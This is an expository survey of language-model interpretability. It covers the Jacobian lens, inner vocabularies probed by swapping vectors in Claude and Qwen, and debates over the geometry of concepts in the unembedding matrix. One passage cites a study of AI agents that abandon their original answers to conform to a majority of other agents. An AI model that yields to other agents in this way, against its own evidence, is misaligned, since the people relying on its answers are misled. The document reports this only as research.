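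Opus 4.5 correctly completes "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. The J-lens showed none of the intermediate results in the first third of the model. The top token became 21 at around 71% of the model's depth, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. The results appeared in the order one would calculate them, and patching showed that each affected the answer at about the depth where it appeared in the lens.

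The model also plans ahead in verse. Given "The soldier marched into the night," it wrote a second line ending in "the coming fight". The J-lens showed "fight" before the model began that line. After the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light". The change from "coming" to "morning" shows that the planned rhyme affected the word before it.

In another test, the researchers asked in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"). The J-lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the correct answer, 大. When the researchers replaced the English words with "long" and "longer", the model answered 长 ("long"). Like the swaps of colour words in Chameleon, this result is consistent with the model using either English words or concepts shared across languages. Nanda expects the vectors for a word and its translation to be similar, and suspects that English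 tokens reach the top of the list partly because their output vectors are longer.

An item in a vocabulary should also be usable in more than one sentence. The researchers tested this by applying the same swap, such as "France" for "China", to prompts about a country's capital, language and continent. They did the same with months, animals and numbers. The answer changed as intended in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. For countries, 42 of 48 swaps worked at normal strength, but none of the 48 swaps of number words did. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or it represents them in directions the J-lens does not find.

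### How much depends on the J-space

The swaps show that J-lens vectors affect the answer, but other directions might carry the same information just as well. To compare them, Anthropic's researchers made a vector for each unspoken word without using the lens. For "China", they averaged the stream over prompts that implied China in different ways and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all the unspoken words. They split this vector into its J-space component, which held about 10 to 15% of the variance, and the remainder. They tested swaps with each part on 90 two-step questions.

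| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed to match |
|---|---|
| The words' J-lens vectors | 60% |
| The J-space component | 61% |
| Everything else | 28% |
| Everything else, with the J-space held fixed | 6% |

In the last row, the researchers kept the relevant J-space content at its original values in every layer. The drop from 28% to 6% indicates that the other 85 to 90% of the vector had worked mostly by changing what later layers wrote into the J-space.

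Some of this advantage follows from how the lens is made. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) shows that the average favours directions with large effects that are consistent across positions and contexts. It also proves that such directions can explain any share of the variance, from almost none to almost all. One would therefore expect this method to find a small but influential component. One would also expect Anthropic's finding that, in the workspace, the next layer's MLP amplifies J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. But the method selects the vector for "ant" only for its effect on the word "ant", so the vector's construction does not by itself make the model answer "6".

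### Processing that bypasses the J-space

The model can do some tasks without the J-space. Anthropic's researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space at the positions of the question that followed. The model changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The J-lens had shown "Spanish" about equally often in both cases, so a word can be readable without the model using it for the task.

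In a second test, the J-lens did not show information that the model was using. The model continued a text with lines of fixed width, which requires tracking the number of characters in each line. No numbers appeared in the J-lens readings, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked the model for the length of the line, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

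The researchers also suppressed the J-space more broadly by removing the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position. They kept any vector whose word was among the model's ten most likely next tokens, to avoid simply blocking its answer. In the strongest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, and translation and summarizing also got much worse. Multiple-choice exams, sentiment classification and finding answers in a given text were almost unaffected. On mathematical word problems, the model lost much less accuracy when it could write out its working, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

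The inner vocabulary can explain only part of what a model does, because much of the work on grammar, formatting and familiar patterns seems to happen outside it. Anthropic's researchers call this work automatic, but they cannot predict which tasks will need the J-space.

The same word can also have different functions at different depths. In one experiment, the model read a sentence about croissants and the Louvre and had to name a country that the sentence did not describe. Removing "France" from the early workspace layers (38 to 54% of the model's depth) made the model about five times as likely to answer "France" by mistake, though it could still name France when asked which country the sentence described. Removing "France" from layers at 75 to 92% made the model less likely to answer "France" to either question. The workspace is therefore not uniform, and the model seems to use "France"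 for reasoning in the early layers and for producing its answer in the late ones.

### Concepts without a token

Like other lenses that rank single output tokens, the J-lens has no entries for words and names longer than one token. When the unspoken step in a question was photosynthesis, Anthropic's researchers found only the fragment "phot".

To handle words that span several tokens, the researchers tried a "template lens" covering about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude wrote short passages that stop just before the word would appear. The researchers averaged the model's vectors at the end of those passages, subtracted the average for other words, and corrected for directions in which all the vectors vary a lot. The template lens showed "photosynthesis" as a whole word. Swapping its vector for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven" changed the model's answer about a composer's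 nationality from Russian to German, although neither name is a single token.

On 126 two-step questions, the J-lens did much worse when the unspoken word was longer, while the template lens did about equally well at all lengths. This suggests that the workspace also contains whole words and names that have no row in W_U. An inner vocabulary can thus differ from the output vocabulary in both content and units. However, the template lens sometimes shows the answer too early, as the tuned lens does, because it too learns from what the model is about to output.

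The concepts the J-lens finds depend on the tokenizer's vocabulary. Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for some Chinese phrases, such as 是什么意思 ("what does it mean"). Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia found such tokens in J-lens readings of Qwen 3.6 27B when a text was ambiguous, as in puns, crossword clues and lines of verse. When they steered the model away from these tokens, it was more likely to miss a pun and treat a joke about boiled eggs as nutritional advice. They call these results preliminary, and they chose the test sentences by hand. An English-based model could have the same concept without the J-lens showing it, because no single token stands for it.

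A list of tokens also leaves out how concepts relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could refer to one spider's eight legs or to the legs of eight spiders. Anthropic's researchers think the model probably adds structure of this kind, but their lens cannot detect it. Even within the workspace, they found readings they could not interpret, and they do not know whether these are noise or unfamiliar concepts.

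### Results on open models

Nanda's group had an early draft of Anthropic's paper and tested its main claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, fitting the lens on 25 prompts. They reproduced the results on translation and misspelled words. Swapping the word the model was about to report had a weak effect in the expected direction. The tests on rhymes and arithmetic failed, which Nanda thinks may be due to experimental error or to Qwen being a less capable model.

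On two-step questions, swapping the intermediate word in Qwen seemed to work at first, but swapping the answer always worked better. This result is the opposite of Claude's and fits the Frenchness explanation. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and included too many pairs like France and Paris. The evidence that two-step answers pass through an unspoken word is therefore much weaker for Qwen than for Claude.

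The J-lens's advantage over the logit lens also varies between models. *Silent Dissent* (2026) studies groups of AI agents in which some members give in to the majority, and looks for the intermediate fact behind an agent's original answer. In two Qwen models, the J-lens detected this fact many layers before the logit lens. In Gemma, both lenses detected it only near the output. In Llama, when the other agents agreed, the J-lens scored 0.52 over the chosen layers and the logit lens 0.07, but in agents that had given in, neither detected much before the last layers. A workspace that starts a third of the way through the layers may therefore be a feature of some models, or of how well the J-lens fits them.

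The clearest negative result comes from a small replication on GPT-2. It measured how highly the J-lens and the logit lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 prompts. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Fitting the J-lens on 150 text sequences instead of 30 made almost no difference.

Next-token rank is probably the wrong test, because the J-lens also came last on it in Sonnet 4.5. If a layer represents "spider" and the model is about to write "8", a lens that correctly ranks "spider" first and "8" far below gets a poor score. Lenses can also score better by naming common tokens. When the replication kept only the largest 1% of the J-lens matrix's entries, the J-lens scored best at 7 of 11 layers, but its top tokens were fillers such as commas and spaces.

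A second test gives stronger evidence against the J-lens. At one layer of GPT-2 small, the J-lens was also worse at predicting each of the next five tokens, even though it takes later positions into account. In GPT-2 medium, its disadvantage grew with the distance to the predicted token. Still, the next five tokens of ordinary text are mostly not the hidden steps of a calculation, and the replication included no prompts with a known unspoken word.

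The two GPT-2 models have only 124 million and 355 million parameters, and the logit lens works unusually well on them. They may do too little multi-step reasoning to need a workspace. Anthropic studied large production models and does not know how the J-space changes with size. A fairer test on GPT-2 would use two-step questions that it can answer and check whether swapping the unspoken word changes the answer.

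## Concept geometry computed from the unembedding matrix

A lens uses the unembedding matrix W_U to turn a vector into a list of tokens, but the list doesn't show how the concepts behind those tokens are related. The rows of W_U, one vector per token, might show this if the angles between them reflect meaning. Researchers can measure these angles, such as the one between "king" and "queen" or between "dog" and "animal", without running the model on any text.

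*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2024) formalizes the idea that models represent concepts as directions. Researchers had meant three different things by this. The first is that differences between word vectors are parallel, so "queen" minus "king" points the same way as "woman" minus "man". The second is that a linear probe can read a concept from a vector, and the third is that adding a vector can change the concept in the output. The paper defines these senses and proves how they are related at the end of the model, where W_U is used to turn a vector into probabilities.

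### Concepts as pairs of words

This analysis treats a language model as two parts. The layers turn a text x into a context vector λ(x), the normalized final vector at the last position. The unembedding matrix W_U has a row γ(y) for each token y, and the token's score before softmax is λ(x) · γ(y).

They define a concept as anything about the output that can change while everything else stays the same. They specify each concept by counterfactual pairs, words that differ only in that concept. For male → female, the pairs include "man" and "woman", "king" and "queen", and "actor" and "actress".

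Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary freely of each other. Sex and language are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English → French and English → Russian are not, because a word that has changed to French is no longer English and so can't change from English to Russian.

A concept W has a direction in W_U, written γ_W, if the differences within its pairs all point the same way. The measurement theorem then takes two steps. Dividing one softmax probability by another cancels their shared denominator, and the remaining difference between rows is a multiple of γ_W:

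ln(P(queen)/P(king)) = λ(x) · (γ(queen) − γ(king)) = α λ(x) · γ_W

The positive number α depends on the pair. If the next word must be "king" or "queen", γ_W therefore acts as a linear probe for which one it will be. A trained probe could also pick up accidental correlations, which a direction taken from counterfactual pairs avoids. For example, a probe trained to detect sex might respond to French if most French text in its training data were about men.

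The first equality holds for any model with a softmax output. A real model fits the theorem only if the second equality also holds, which requires the differences to be parallel.

The intervention theorem concerns context vectors. "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England" produce context vectors that ideally differ only in sex. If all such differences point the same way, they define a second direction, λ_W. Park and colleagues prove that λ_W has a positive dot product with γ_W and a zero dot product with the direction of every separable concept. Adding λ_W to a context vector makes "queen" more likely relative to "king" but leaves the odds between "king" and "roi" unchanged.

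### An inner product based on meaning

The two directions for a concept, γ_W and λ_W, are usually different vectors. Relating them requires an inner product, a rule that turns two vectors into a number and so defines lengths and angles. Training gives no reason to prefer the familiar dot product. Doubling the first number in every row of W_U and halving the first number in every context vector changes the angles between rows but leaves all the scores the same. Any other invertible change of coordinates for the rows can also be cancelled by a matching change to the context vectors.

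Park and colleagues propose choosing the rule by meaning. A causal inner product is one under which separable concepts are orthogonal, meaning at right angles. To find one without listing thousands of concepts, they make an assumption about tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary: a token's value on one concept should be uncorrelated with its value on a separable one. Learning that a random word is French, for instance, says little about whether it refers to a woman. If enough separable concepts exist to span the space, this leads to a family of inner products with one free number per dimension. Park and colleagues have no principle for choosing among them and use the simplest:

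⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′

Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the rows of W_U. It measures how much each coordinate varies across the vocabulary and how much each pair of coordinates varies together.

A vocabulary of four words in two dimensions shows what the formula does.

| Token | Row of W_U |
|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) |
| queen | (2, 0) |
| roi | (1, 1) |
| reine | (3, 1) |

The male-to-female difference is (2, 0) in both languages, and the English-to-French difference is (1, 1) for both sexes. Their dot product is 2 and their cosine is 0.71, so sex and language look closely related. The covariance matrix has rows (1.25, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25), and its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 5). Multiplying (1, 1) by the inverse gives (0, 4), whose dot product with (2, 0) is zero, so the two concepts are orthogonal under the causal inner product.

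The same matrix converts γ_W into λ_W. Here it turns (2, 0) into (2, −2), and the difference matters for steering:

| Vector added to the context | Change in "queen" minus "king" | Change in "roi" minus "king" |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 4 | 2 |
| (2, −2) | 4 | 0 |

Adding the uncorrected direction would also push the model towards French.

An equivalent method is to transform the rows first and then use the ordinary dot product:

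g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − average row)

Statisticians call this whitening. It stretches and squeezes the cloud of token vectors until it has the same spread in every direction, which leaves the coordinates uncorrelated.

### Twenty-seven concepts in Llama-2

Park and colleagues tested the theory on Llama-2-7B with 27 concepts. They took 22 from a standard set of word analogies, such as verb forms, plurals, and countries and their capitals. Four more were translations between languages, and one paired common words with rarer synonyms, such as "bad" with "terrible". Each concept had between 4 and 63 word pairs. Both words in a pair had to be single tokens, which ruled out "princess" because Llama-2 splits it into "prin" and "cess".

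For each word pair in a concept, the researchers averaged the differences of the other pairs and checked whether that pair's difference pointed in the same direction. In 26 of the 27 concepts, the pairs lined up much better than random pairs of words did. The exception was the step from a thing to one of its parts, such as "bus" to "seats". This is the strongest result in the paper, because the softmax formula doesn't require "actress" minus "actor" to resemble "queen" minus "king".

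Most of the 27 directions were also nearly orthogonal to one another under the causal inner product. The exceptions formed blocks of related concepts, such as verb forms and pairs of languages. Shared words could explain part of this overlap. For example, "adding" appears in both the pair "add" and "adding" and the pair "adding" and "adds", so the two differences would have a cosine of −0.5 even if the three words had orthogonal vectors of equal length. Shared words don't as easily explain why the lowercase → uppercase direction overlapped with every pair of languages except French → Spanish. That exception may exist because French and Spanish have similar rules for capital letters, whereas German capitalizes all nouns.

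The ordinary dot product worked surprisingly well in Llama-2. It failed mainly on particular concepts. For example, the step from a word to a rarer synonym overlapped with many concepts it should have been separate from. In Gemma-2B, the causal inner product still captured meaning, but the ordinary dot product did not. Park and colleagues suggest this may be because Gemma uses the same matrix for input and output.

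A test of the measurement theorem used Llama-2's context vectors for passages from French and Spanish Wikipedia. The French → Spanish direction separated the two sets of vectors, and the male → female direction did not. The passages were not counterfactual pairs, so the French → Spanish direction worked outside the data that defined it.

To test the intervention theorem, they used fifteen prompts that the model would continue with "king". After "Long live the", adding a small multiple of the male → female vector made "Queen" the top token, and a larger multiple made "queen" the top token. The odds between "king" and "King" hardly changed. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the largest multiples gave "woman" instead of "queen".

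These interventions are weaker evidence than they appear. The changed vector goes straight into W_U, so adding c λ_W changes the score of "queen" minus the score of "king" by c λ_W · (γ(queen) − γ(king)) for every prompt. Anyone could calculate that number from W_U without running the model. The experiment therefore mostly measures the angles between rows of W_U, and does not test how later layers process a changed vector.

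### Animals, mammals and simplices

Many concepts have no counterfactual pairs. For example, no word differs from "dog" only in not being an animal. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines a category by the set of tokens that belong to it. One category is subordinate to another if its tokens are a subset of the other's, as with mammals and animals.

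A vector for "animal" should make animal words more likely without changing the relative odds of different animals. Every animal token must therefore have the same dot product with the vector, because if the dot product were higher for "dog" than for "cat", adding the vector would raise the odds of "dog" over "cat". With a suitable choice of origin, the dot product must be zero for every non-animal token. Park and colleagues expect trained models to meet these conditions only approximately.

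The researchers set the vector's squared length equal to the score that the animal tokens share. The vector needs a definite length because subtracting one category's vector from another's makes sense only if both have one.

They then prove that the levels of a hierarchy are orthogonal:

- animal · (mammal − animal) = 0
- animal · (bird − mammal) = 0
- (animal − plant) · (bird − mammal) = 0

For three successive levels of a hierarchy, such as animal, mammal and dog, the vector from animal to mammal is orthogonal to the vector from mammal to dog.

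These relations follow from the requirement about odds. If the animal vector pointed even slightly from "mammal" towards "bird", adding it would favour birds over mammals. For example, "animal" could be (2, 0, 0), "mammal" (2, 1, 0) and "bird" (2, 0, 1). The mammal and bird vectors both contain the animal vector and differ only in the other two dimensions.

Park and colleagues also prove that the vectors for a set of alternatives, such as mammal, bird and fish, form a simplex, provided that the model can give the alternatives any combination of probabilities. A simplex is a triangle for three categories, a tetrahedron for four, and the equivalent in more dimensions for larger sets. The triangle lets the model make fish more likely without changing the odds between mammals and birds, by moving towards the fish corner at right angles to the opposite side. This would be impossible if the three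 vectors lay on one line.

### The WordNet test

The researchers tested the theory on WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. They used Gemma-2B, which has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and a residual stream with 2,048 dimensions, and kept the 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories with at least 50 tokens each.

They whitened the rows of W_U and fitted one vector per category with a form of linear discriminant analysis. This method looks for a direction along which the words in a category have nearly the same value and other words have clearly different values. As predicted, the cosine between a parent's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors was close to zero across the noun hierarchy. Results for verbs and for Llama-3-8B were similar.

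They also calculated what happens to the scores of individual words when a category vector is added to the context:

| Vector added | Change between the two categories | Change between two subcategories |
|---|---|---|
| plant → animal | 5.1 ± 1.2 | mammal → reptile: −0.1 ± 1.2 |
| fluid → solid | 9.8 ± 1.1 | crystal → food: 0.4 ± 1.5 |
| scientist → contestant | 14.4 ± 0.9 | athlete → player: −0.2 ± 1.1 |

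The figures are averages over pairs of words, with standard deviations. On average, moving from plants to animals favours neither mammals nor reptiles, but the separation is less clean for individual words. Changes of 1.2 in the score were common in either direction, and a change of that size multiplies the odds between two words by 3.3. As with the steering of "king" and "queen", these numbers depend only on W_U.

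### The same shapes from random categories

In December 2024, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argued in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that the orthogonality and the simplices would appear in almost any data. They reran the original code with three changes.

They first replaced the animals with emotions, such as joy and sadness. Words for joy had values near zero along the sadness direction, although one might expect opposites to have negative values. They then made up five meaningless categories of about a hundred words each, one of which included "toaster", "penguin", "jelly" and "cactus". These categories gave similar plots and also formed a simplex. Finally, they went back to animals but replaced W_U with random numbers, as in a model before training, and the same shapes appeared.

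Their explanation starts with whitening. When a model has at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening can make all the token vectors exactly orthogonal, and then every hierarchy that anyone invents will satisfy the theorem. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* illustrates this with six tokens, a to f, in six dimensions. After whitening (and ignoring the subtraction of the average), each token has its own axis:

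a = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), b = (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0), and so on

Let a, b and c be "bleggs" and let d, e and f be "rubes". Among the bleggs, a is a "lant", b a "nant" and c a "blip". The words mean nothing, and the tokens in each group need have nothing in common. A vector with the same score for every blegg and zero for every rube is the average of a, b and c:

blegg = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0)

Its squared length is 1/3, the same as its dot product with each blegg, as the definition requires. The vector for "lant" is simply a, and the vector for "nant" is b. Then:

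- blegg · (lant − blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0
- blegg · (lant − nant) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0
- (blegg − rube) · (lant − nant) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

(The post uses the sum a + b + c for "blegg", which gives −2 in the first line. The relation holds for the average.)

Gemma-2B has far more tokens than dimensions, so whitening cannot make all of its token vectors orthogonal. But random directions in a high-dimensional space are already nearly orthogonal. The cosine between two of them averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√n in n dimensions, or about 0.02 in Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions. Two concept vectors with a cosine of 0.02 may therefore have no more structure than two random ones.

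The simplices are even easier to get. Three points form a triangle unless they lie on a line, and four form a tetrahedron unless they lie in a plane. In 2,048 dimensions, a handful of random vectors will almost always form a simplex.

The fitting method makes even random categories look tidy. Giving a hundred words the same value along one direction imposes a hundred equations on 2,048 unknowns, which leaves enough freedom to find a solution even if the words are unrelated. Park and colleagues plotted animals and mammals using vectors fitted to all the words, with none held out. A reader commenting on *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* similarly notes that mammal words will land in the expected corner of the plot because the same words determined its axes.

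Golechha and colleagues also object to the definitions. "King" and "queen" differ in sex, but also in first letter and in rank in a deck of cards, so a single pair doesn't identify one concept. Concepts such as truthfulness have no obvious single-token pairs. The definition of a causal inner product requires separable concepts to be orthogonal but doesn't constrain related concepts, so a rule that made all concepts orthogonal would satisfy it.

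### Which findings survive

In a public reply, Park agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines and said a new version of the paper included them. The most useful baseline shuffles the rows of W_U among the tokens. This gives "mammal" a random set of vectors, which is still a subset of the vectors for "animal". The table compares the results for Gemma-2B in the final version, published at ICLR in 2025.

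| Test | Real rows | Shuffled rows |
|---|---|---|
| Score of new words on their category's vector (1 if they fit, 0 if not) | About 1 | About 0 |
| Cosine between related categories, such as mammal and bird | Clearly positive | About 0 |
| Cosine between parent and child minus parent, fitted on all words | About 0 | About 0 |
| The same, with each category fitted on its own random 70% of words | About 0 | About −0.2 |

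The third row supports the critics. If a child category is a subset of its parent, orthogonality follows even for shuffled vectors, as in the blegg example but with more tokens. Park and colleagues derive this result themselves in an appendix.

Fitting each category on its own 70% of words can leave some of a child's words out of its parent's sample. If the vector for "blegg" uses only a and b while the vector for "blip" still uses c, the two have nothing in common, and blegg · (blip − blegg) is −1/2 instead of 0. With random vectors and 70% samples, simple averages should give a cosine of about −0.2 when the child has a third to a half of its parent's words, which matches the shuffled result. With the real rows, the cosine stayed near zero, so the row for an animal word missing from the parent's sample must still have something in common with the rows for the animal words in it.

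This is nearly the same fact as the one in the first row. If new mammal words score as high on the animal vector as the words used to fit it, then the mammal vector contains the animal vector in full, and the difference between the two is orthogonal to the animal vector. The hierarchical orthogonality therefore adds little to the finding that category membership can be read linearly from the rows of W_U. That finding is sound. Random categories would fail the test on new words because their members have nothing in common that a new word could share.

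Another of the new baselines is less convincing. Park and colleagues replaced each parent with a randomly chosen category and found a cosine far from zero, which they took as evidence that high dimensions alone do not explain the orthogonality. But if an unrelated parent p and child c are orthogonal and equally long, the cosine between p and c − p is −0.71, because subtracting p leaves a vector that points partly away from p. Near-orthogonality in high dimensions would therefore also produce a cosine far from zero.

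The researchers also repeated the orthogonality test in Gemma-2B without whitening, and the cosines were no longer close to zero. They see this as support for the causal inner product, but it could equally mean that whitening creates the orthogonality. Both readings fit the result, because the test used all the words, and under those conditions even shuffled rows become orthogonal after whitening.

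The emotion test is weaker evidence against the theory than the random categories. Park pointed out that the critics' plot had not used a vector for joy. With one fitted to the critics' word lists, the cosine between sadness and joy was 0.22, and the cosine between sadness and the difference between the two was 0.68, far from the zero of a right angle. The theory also predicts that words for joy score zero on sadness, as "table" should, because neither names a kind of sadness. One would steer from joy to sadness by adding the difference between the two vectors, so opposites don't need to have a negative cosine.

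The simplices have the weakest support. We can learn almost nothing about a model from a simplex of category vectors alone. Park replied that the theory also predicts that each category's tokens gather at its own corner, and that in practice they are slightly dispersed. The new baselines do not cover this prediction.

The evidence from counterfactual pairs is largely unaffected. Each pair was compared with the average of the other pairs for the same concept, so random vectors would not make "queen" minus "king" line up with the male → female average. But the near-orthogonality of unrelated concepts, which Park and colleagues first offered as evidence for the causal inner product, is expected by default.

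### Where the hierarchy could come from

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) offers a different explanation for the arrangement of categories. Words that are close together in WordNet also tend to appear near each other in text. The paper studies word2vec, an older method that gives each word a single vector based on the words around it. It proves that, under mild conditions on the co-occurrence statistics, the largest principal components of these vectors (the directions in which they vary most) separate broad branches, such as animals and plants, and smaller components separate finer branches within them.

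The conference version, *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Representations Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, reports the same pattern in the rows of Gemma 2B's W_U. It concludes that the hierarchy is real and robust but need not come from exactly orthogonal concept directions. Because word2vec has no stack of layers, a hierarchy in W_U is weak evidence about what a language model's layers compute. The statistics of the text may be enough to produce the hierarchy.

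### Concepts built from attributes

Each row of W_U describes only a single token. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that the method of Park and colleagues therefore can't represent the fact that Babe Ruth was a baseball player. The method also covers only the last layer, because whitening W_U gives no rule for the vectors in earlier layers.

Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, builds on the same framework but defines categories by their attributes. An object with vector v has an attribute m if its value along the attribute's direction is high enough:

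v · ℓ_m ≥ τ_m

Each attribute divides the space in two, and a concept is the region where all its attributes hold. For example, the region for "bird of prey" is where the regions for "can fly" and "can hunt" overlap. These concepts form a lattice, which means that any two have a most specific concept that covers both (their join) and a most general concept that falls under both (their meet).

Xiong proves that directions and thresholds always produce such a lattice. The proof holds for any table of objects and yes-or-no attributes, including one made from random directions, so it is not evidence about language models. That evidence has to come from testing whether the directions recover real attributes.

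To test this, Xiong used WordNet terms for animals, plants, food, events and cognition, and had GPT-4o write the attributes and mark which terms have them. Xiong took the object vectors from the last layer instead of W_U and averaged them over the tokens of each name and over its synonyms, so "German shepherd" can have a vector even though it is not a single token.

For animals in Llama-3.1-8B, fitted directions recovered the attributes with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 82.5%, compared with 45.3% for random directions. For events, the scores were 71.5% and 48.6%. Xiong also predicted which categories contain which others by checking whether one category has the attributes that are prominent in the other. These predictions scored 77.1% for animals, compared with 47.3% for random directions. The comparison with random directions addresses only part of the critics'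 objection, because it used meaningless directions for real attributes. Fitting directions to meaningless attributes would show how much of the score comes from the fitting.

The combined concepts seem to follow logic less closely than the word "lattice" suggests. The top terms for the join of "eagle" and "falcon" included "raptor" and "bird", which cover both. But the top terms for the meet of "horse" and "zebra" included "pony", "stallion" and "foal". A meet should contain only things that are both horses and zebras, and a pony is not a zebra, so this list shows similarity to horses rather than the intersection of two sets. Xiong's method still ranked the correct meets and joins higher than a simple average of the two vectors did on 200 pairs from each domain, so the attributes add information.

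## Does the unembedding geometry hold inside the model?

Some of the structure in W_U is real. The difference between "king" and "queen" points the same way as other male-to-female differences, and animal words share a readable direction. But a model does most of its work many layers before it uses W_U, and a simple argument suggests that this structure reveals little about that work:

1. The formal results about W_U concern only the final layer.
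2. The middle layers use an inner vocabulary that differs from the output vocabulary.
3. So geometry read from W_U describes output words, not the concepts the model computes with.

The first premise is correct, but the second is ambiguous because an inner vocabulary can differ from the output vocabulary in coordinates, units or content. Some of these differences support the conclusion much better than others.

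### What the theorems cover

The theorems of Park and colleagues depend on the formula for a token's score. As Lee and colleagues point out in their survey, this formula applies only to the vector after the last layer. A vector from layer 15 passes through every later layer before the model computes the scores. Dividing the probability of "queen" by that of "king" still cancels the softmax denominator, but the ratio no longer depends on a simple dot product with the layer-15 vector.

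The survey finds the same limit in the later work on hierarchies and in a 2024 analysis by Jiang and colleagues of why training with softmax encourages linear structure. None of these proofs establishes a claim about middle layers, but that is not evidence that the geometry is different there.

One part of the framework extends to every layer. If researchers measure a concept by the dot product h · v and then add αv to h, the measurement rises by α|v|². Lee and colleagues use this to connect measuring a concept with changing it, without assuming that h comes from the final layer. But the equation also holds for a random v, so it provides no information about a model. The theorems connect such a measurement to word probabilities at the last layer, though from a middle layer that connection depends on everything the remaining layers do.

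The survey also distinguishes between whether a model forms a linear representation and whether it uses one. The theorems about W_U concern use at the last layer, while most probing experiments concern formation in the middle layers, so neither can substitute for the other.

### The same words in different coordinates

Suppose a middle layer represents exactly the same items as the output, and one fixed matrix J converts each of its vectors h into a final-layer vector Jh. A token with unembedding row γ then has the score γ · (Jh) = (Jᵀγ) · h, so the layer's own vector for that token is Jᵀγ. If J is the average Jacobian, this is the token's J-lens vector.

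Let J have the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and let the vocabulary have four tokens.

| Token | Row of W_U | Row of W_U J |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| B | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| C | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| D | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

A and B are at right angles in W_U, but their middle-layer vectors have a cosine of 0.71. The plain angles in W_U therefore do not apply to this layer.

The causal inner product does better if we recompute the covariance from the middle-layer vectors. Their covariance matrix has rows (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), and its inverse has rows (4, −2) and (−2, 2). Multiplying B's vector (0, 1) by the inverse gives (−2, 2), whose dot product with A's vector (1, 1) is 0, so A and B are orthogonal again. With the original covariance of W_U, which is 0.5 times the identity matrix, the cosine would stay at 0.71.

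The same is true for any invertible J. Write C for the covariance of the rows of W_U. Replacing every γ with Jᵀγ changes the covariance to JᵀCJ, whose inverse is J⁻¹C⁻¹(Jᵀ)⁻¹. The whitened product of two middle-layer vectors is then:

(Jᵀγ)ᵀ J⁻¹C⁻¹(Jᵀ)⁻¹ (Jᵀγ′) = γᵀ (JJ⁻¹) C⁻¹ ((Jᵀ)⁻¹Jᵀ) γ′ = γᵀC⁻¹γ′

J cancels out, so all whitened lengths and angles stay the same, including those of differences such as "queen" minus "king". A linear change of coordinates alone is therefore no reason to reject the whitened geometry of W_U.

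It gives no independent support for that geometry either. If J is invertible, the algebra guarantees that the whitened J-lens vectors have the same geometry at every layer, so finding that geometry at layer 15 would not be evidence of how concepts are arranged there.

*J-CoT* (2026) uses this kind of correspondence. It builds a separate set of J-lens vectors for each layer but keeps the tokens in the same order, so the same list of token weights can describe a vector at either of two layers. It does not treat the two vectors as equal.

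### Maps that lose or mix information

The proof requires J to be invertible. If J shrinks a direction to zero, whitening cannot restore differences along it. If J shrinks a direction to a thousandth of its length, whitening has to stretch it a thousandfold, along with any errors in the estimate of J.

*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly the next-token prediction reacts to small changes at a given layer. In GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions, the effective number of directions that mattered was 131 at layer 11 and 18 at layer 3. The prediction was tens of millions of times more sensitive to some directions than to others. But this ratio was only twice as large at layer 3 as at layer 11, so most of the imbalance was already present near the output. The large ratio is therefore weak evidence that the layers in between are close to losing information.

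The proof also requires J to be the same for every text. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) reports that, for a given input, a single matrix can reproduce a model's output vector almost exactly when the attention weights and other nonlinear parts are held at their values for that input. A different input needs a different matrix, so this kind of linearity does not meet the proof's requirement.

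Suppose the Jacobian in the toy example leaves the two coordinates unchanged for half of all texts and swaps them for the other half. Both maps are invertible and preserve the whitened geometry, but every entry of their average is 0.5. A lens based on that average could not distinguish A from B, because both would get the vector (0.5, 0.5). Real Jacobians must have more in common than these two maps wherever the J-lens gives sensible readings. They could differ greatly in layers where its readings are noise, as in roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

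### Testing the output geometry at earlier layers

*FishBack* directly tests the effect of applying the output geometry at an earlier layer without converting it. The task was to steer a model from one verb form to another, such as "run" to "runs", while changing unrelated predictions as little as possible.

The method starts with H, the covariance of the rows of W_U when each token counts in proportion to its current probability. For a small change Δ to the final vector, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is about ½ ΔᵀHΔ. A small change δ at an earlier layer reaches the final layer as Jδ, so its cost is:

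½ δᵀ(JᵀHJ)δ

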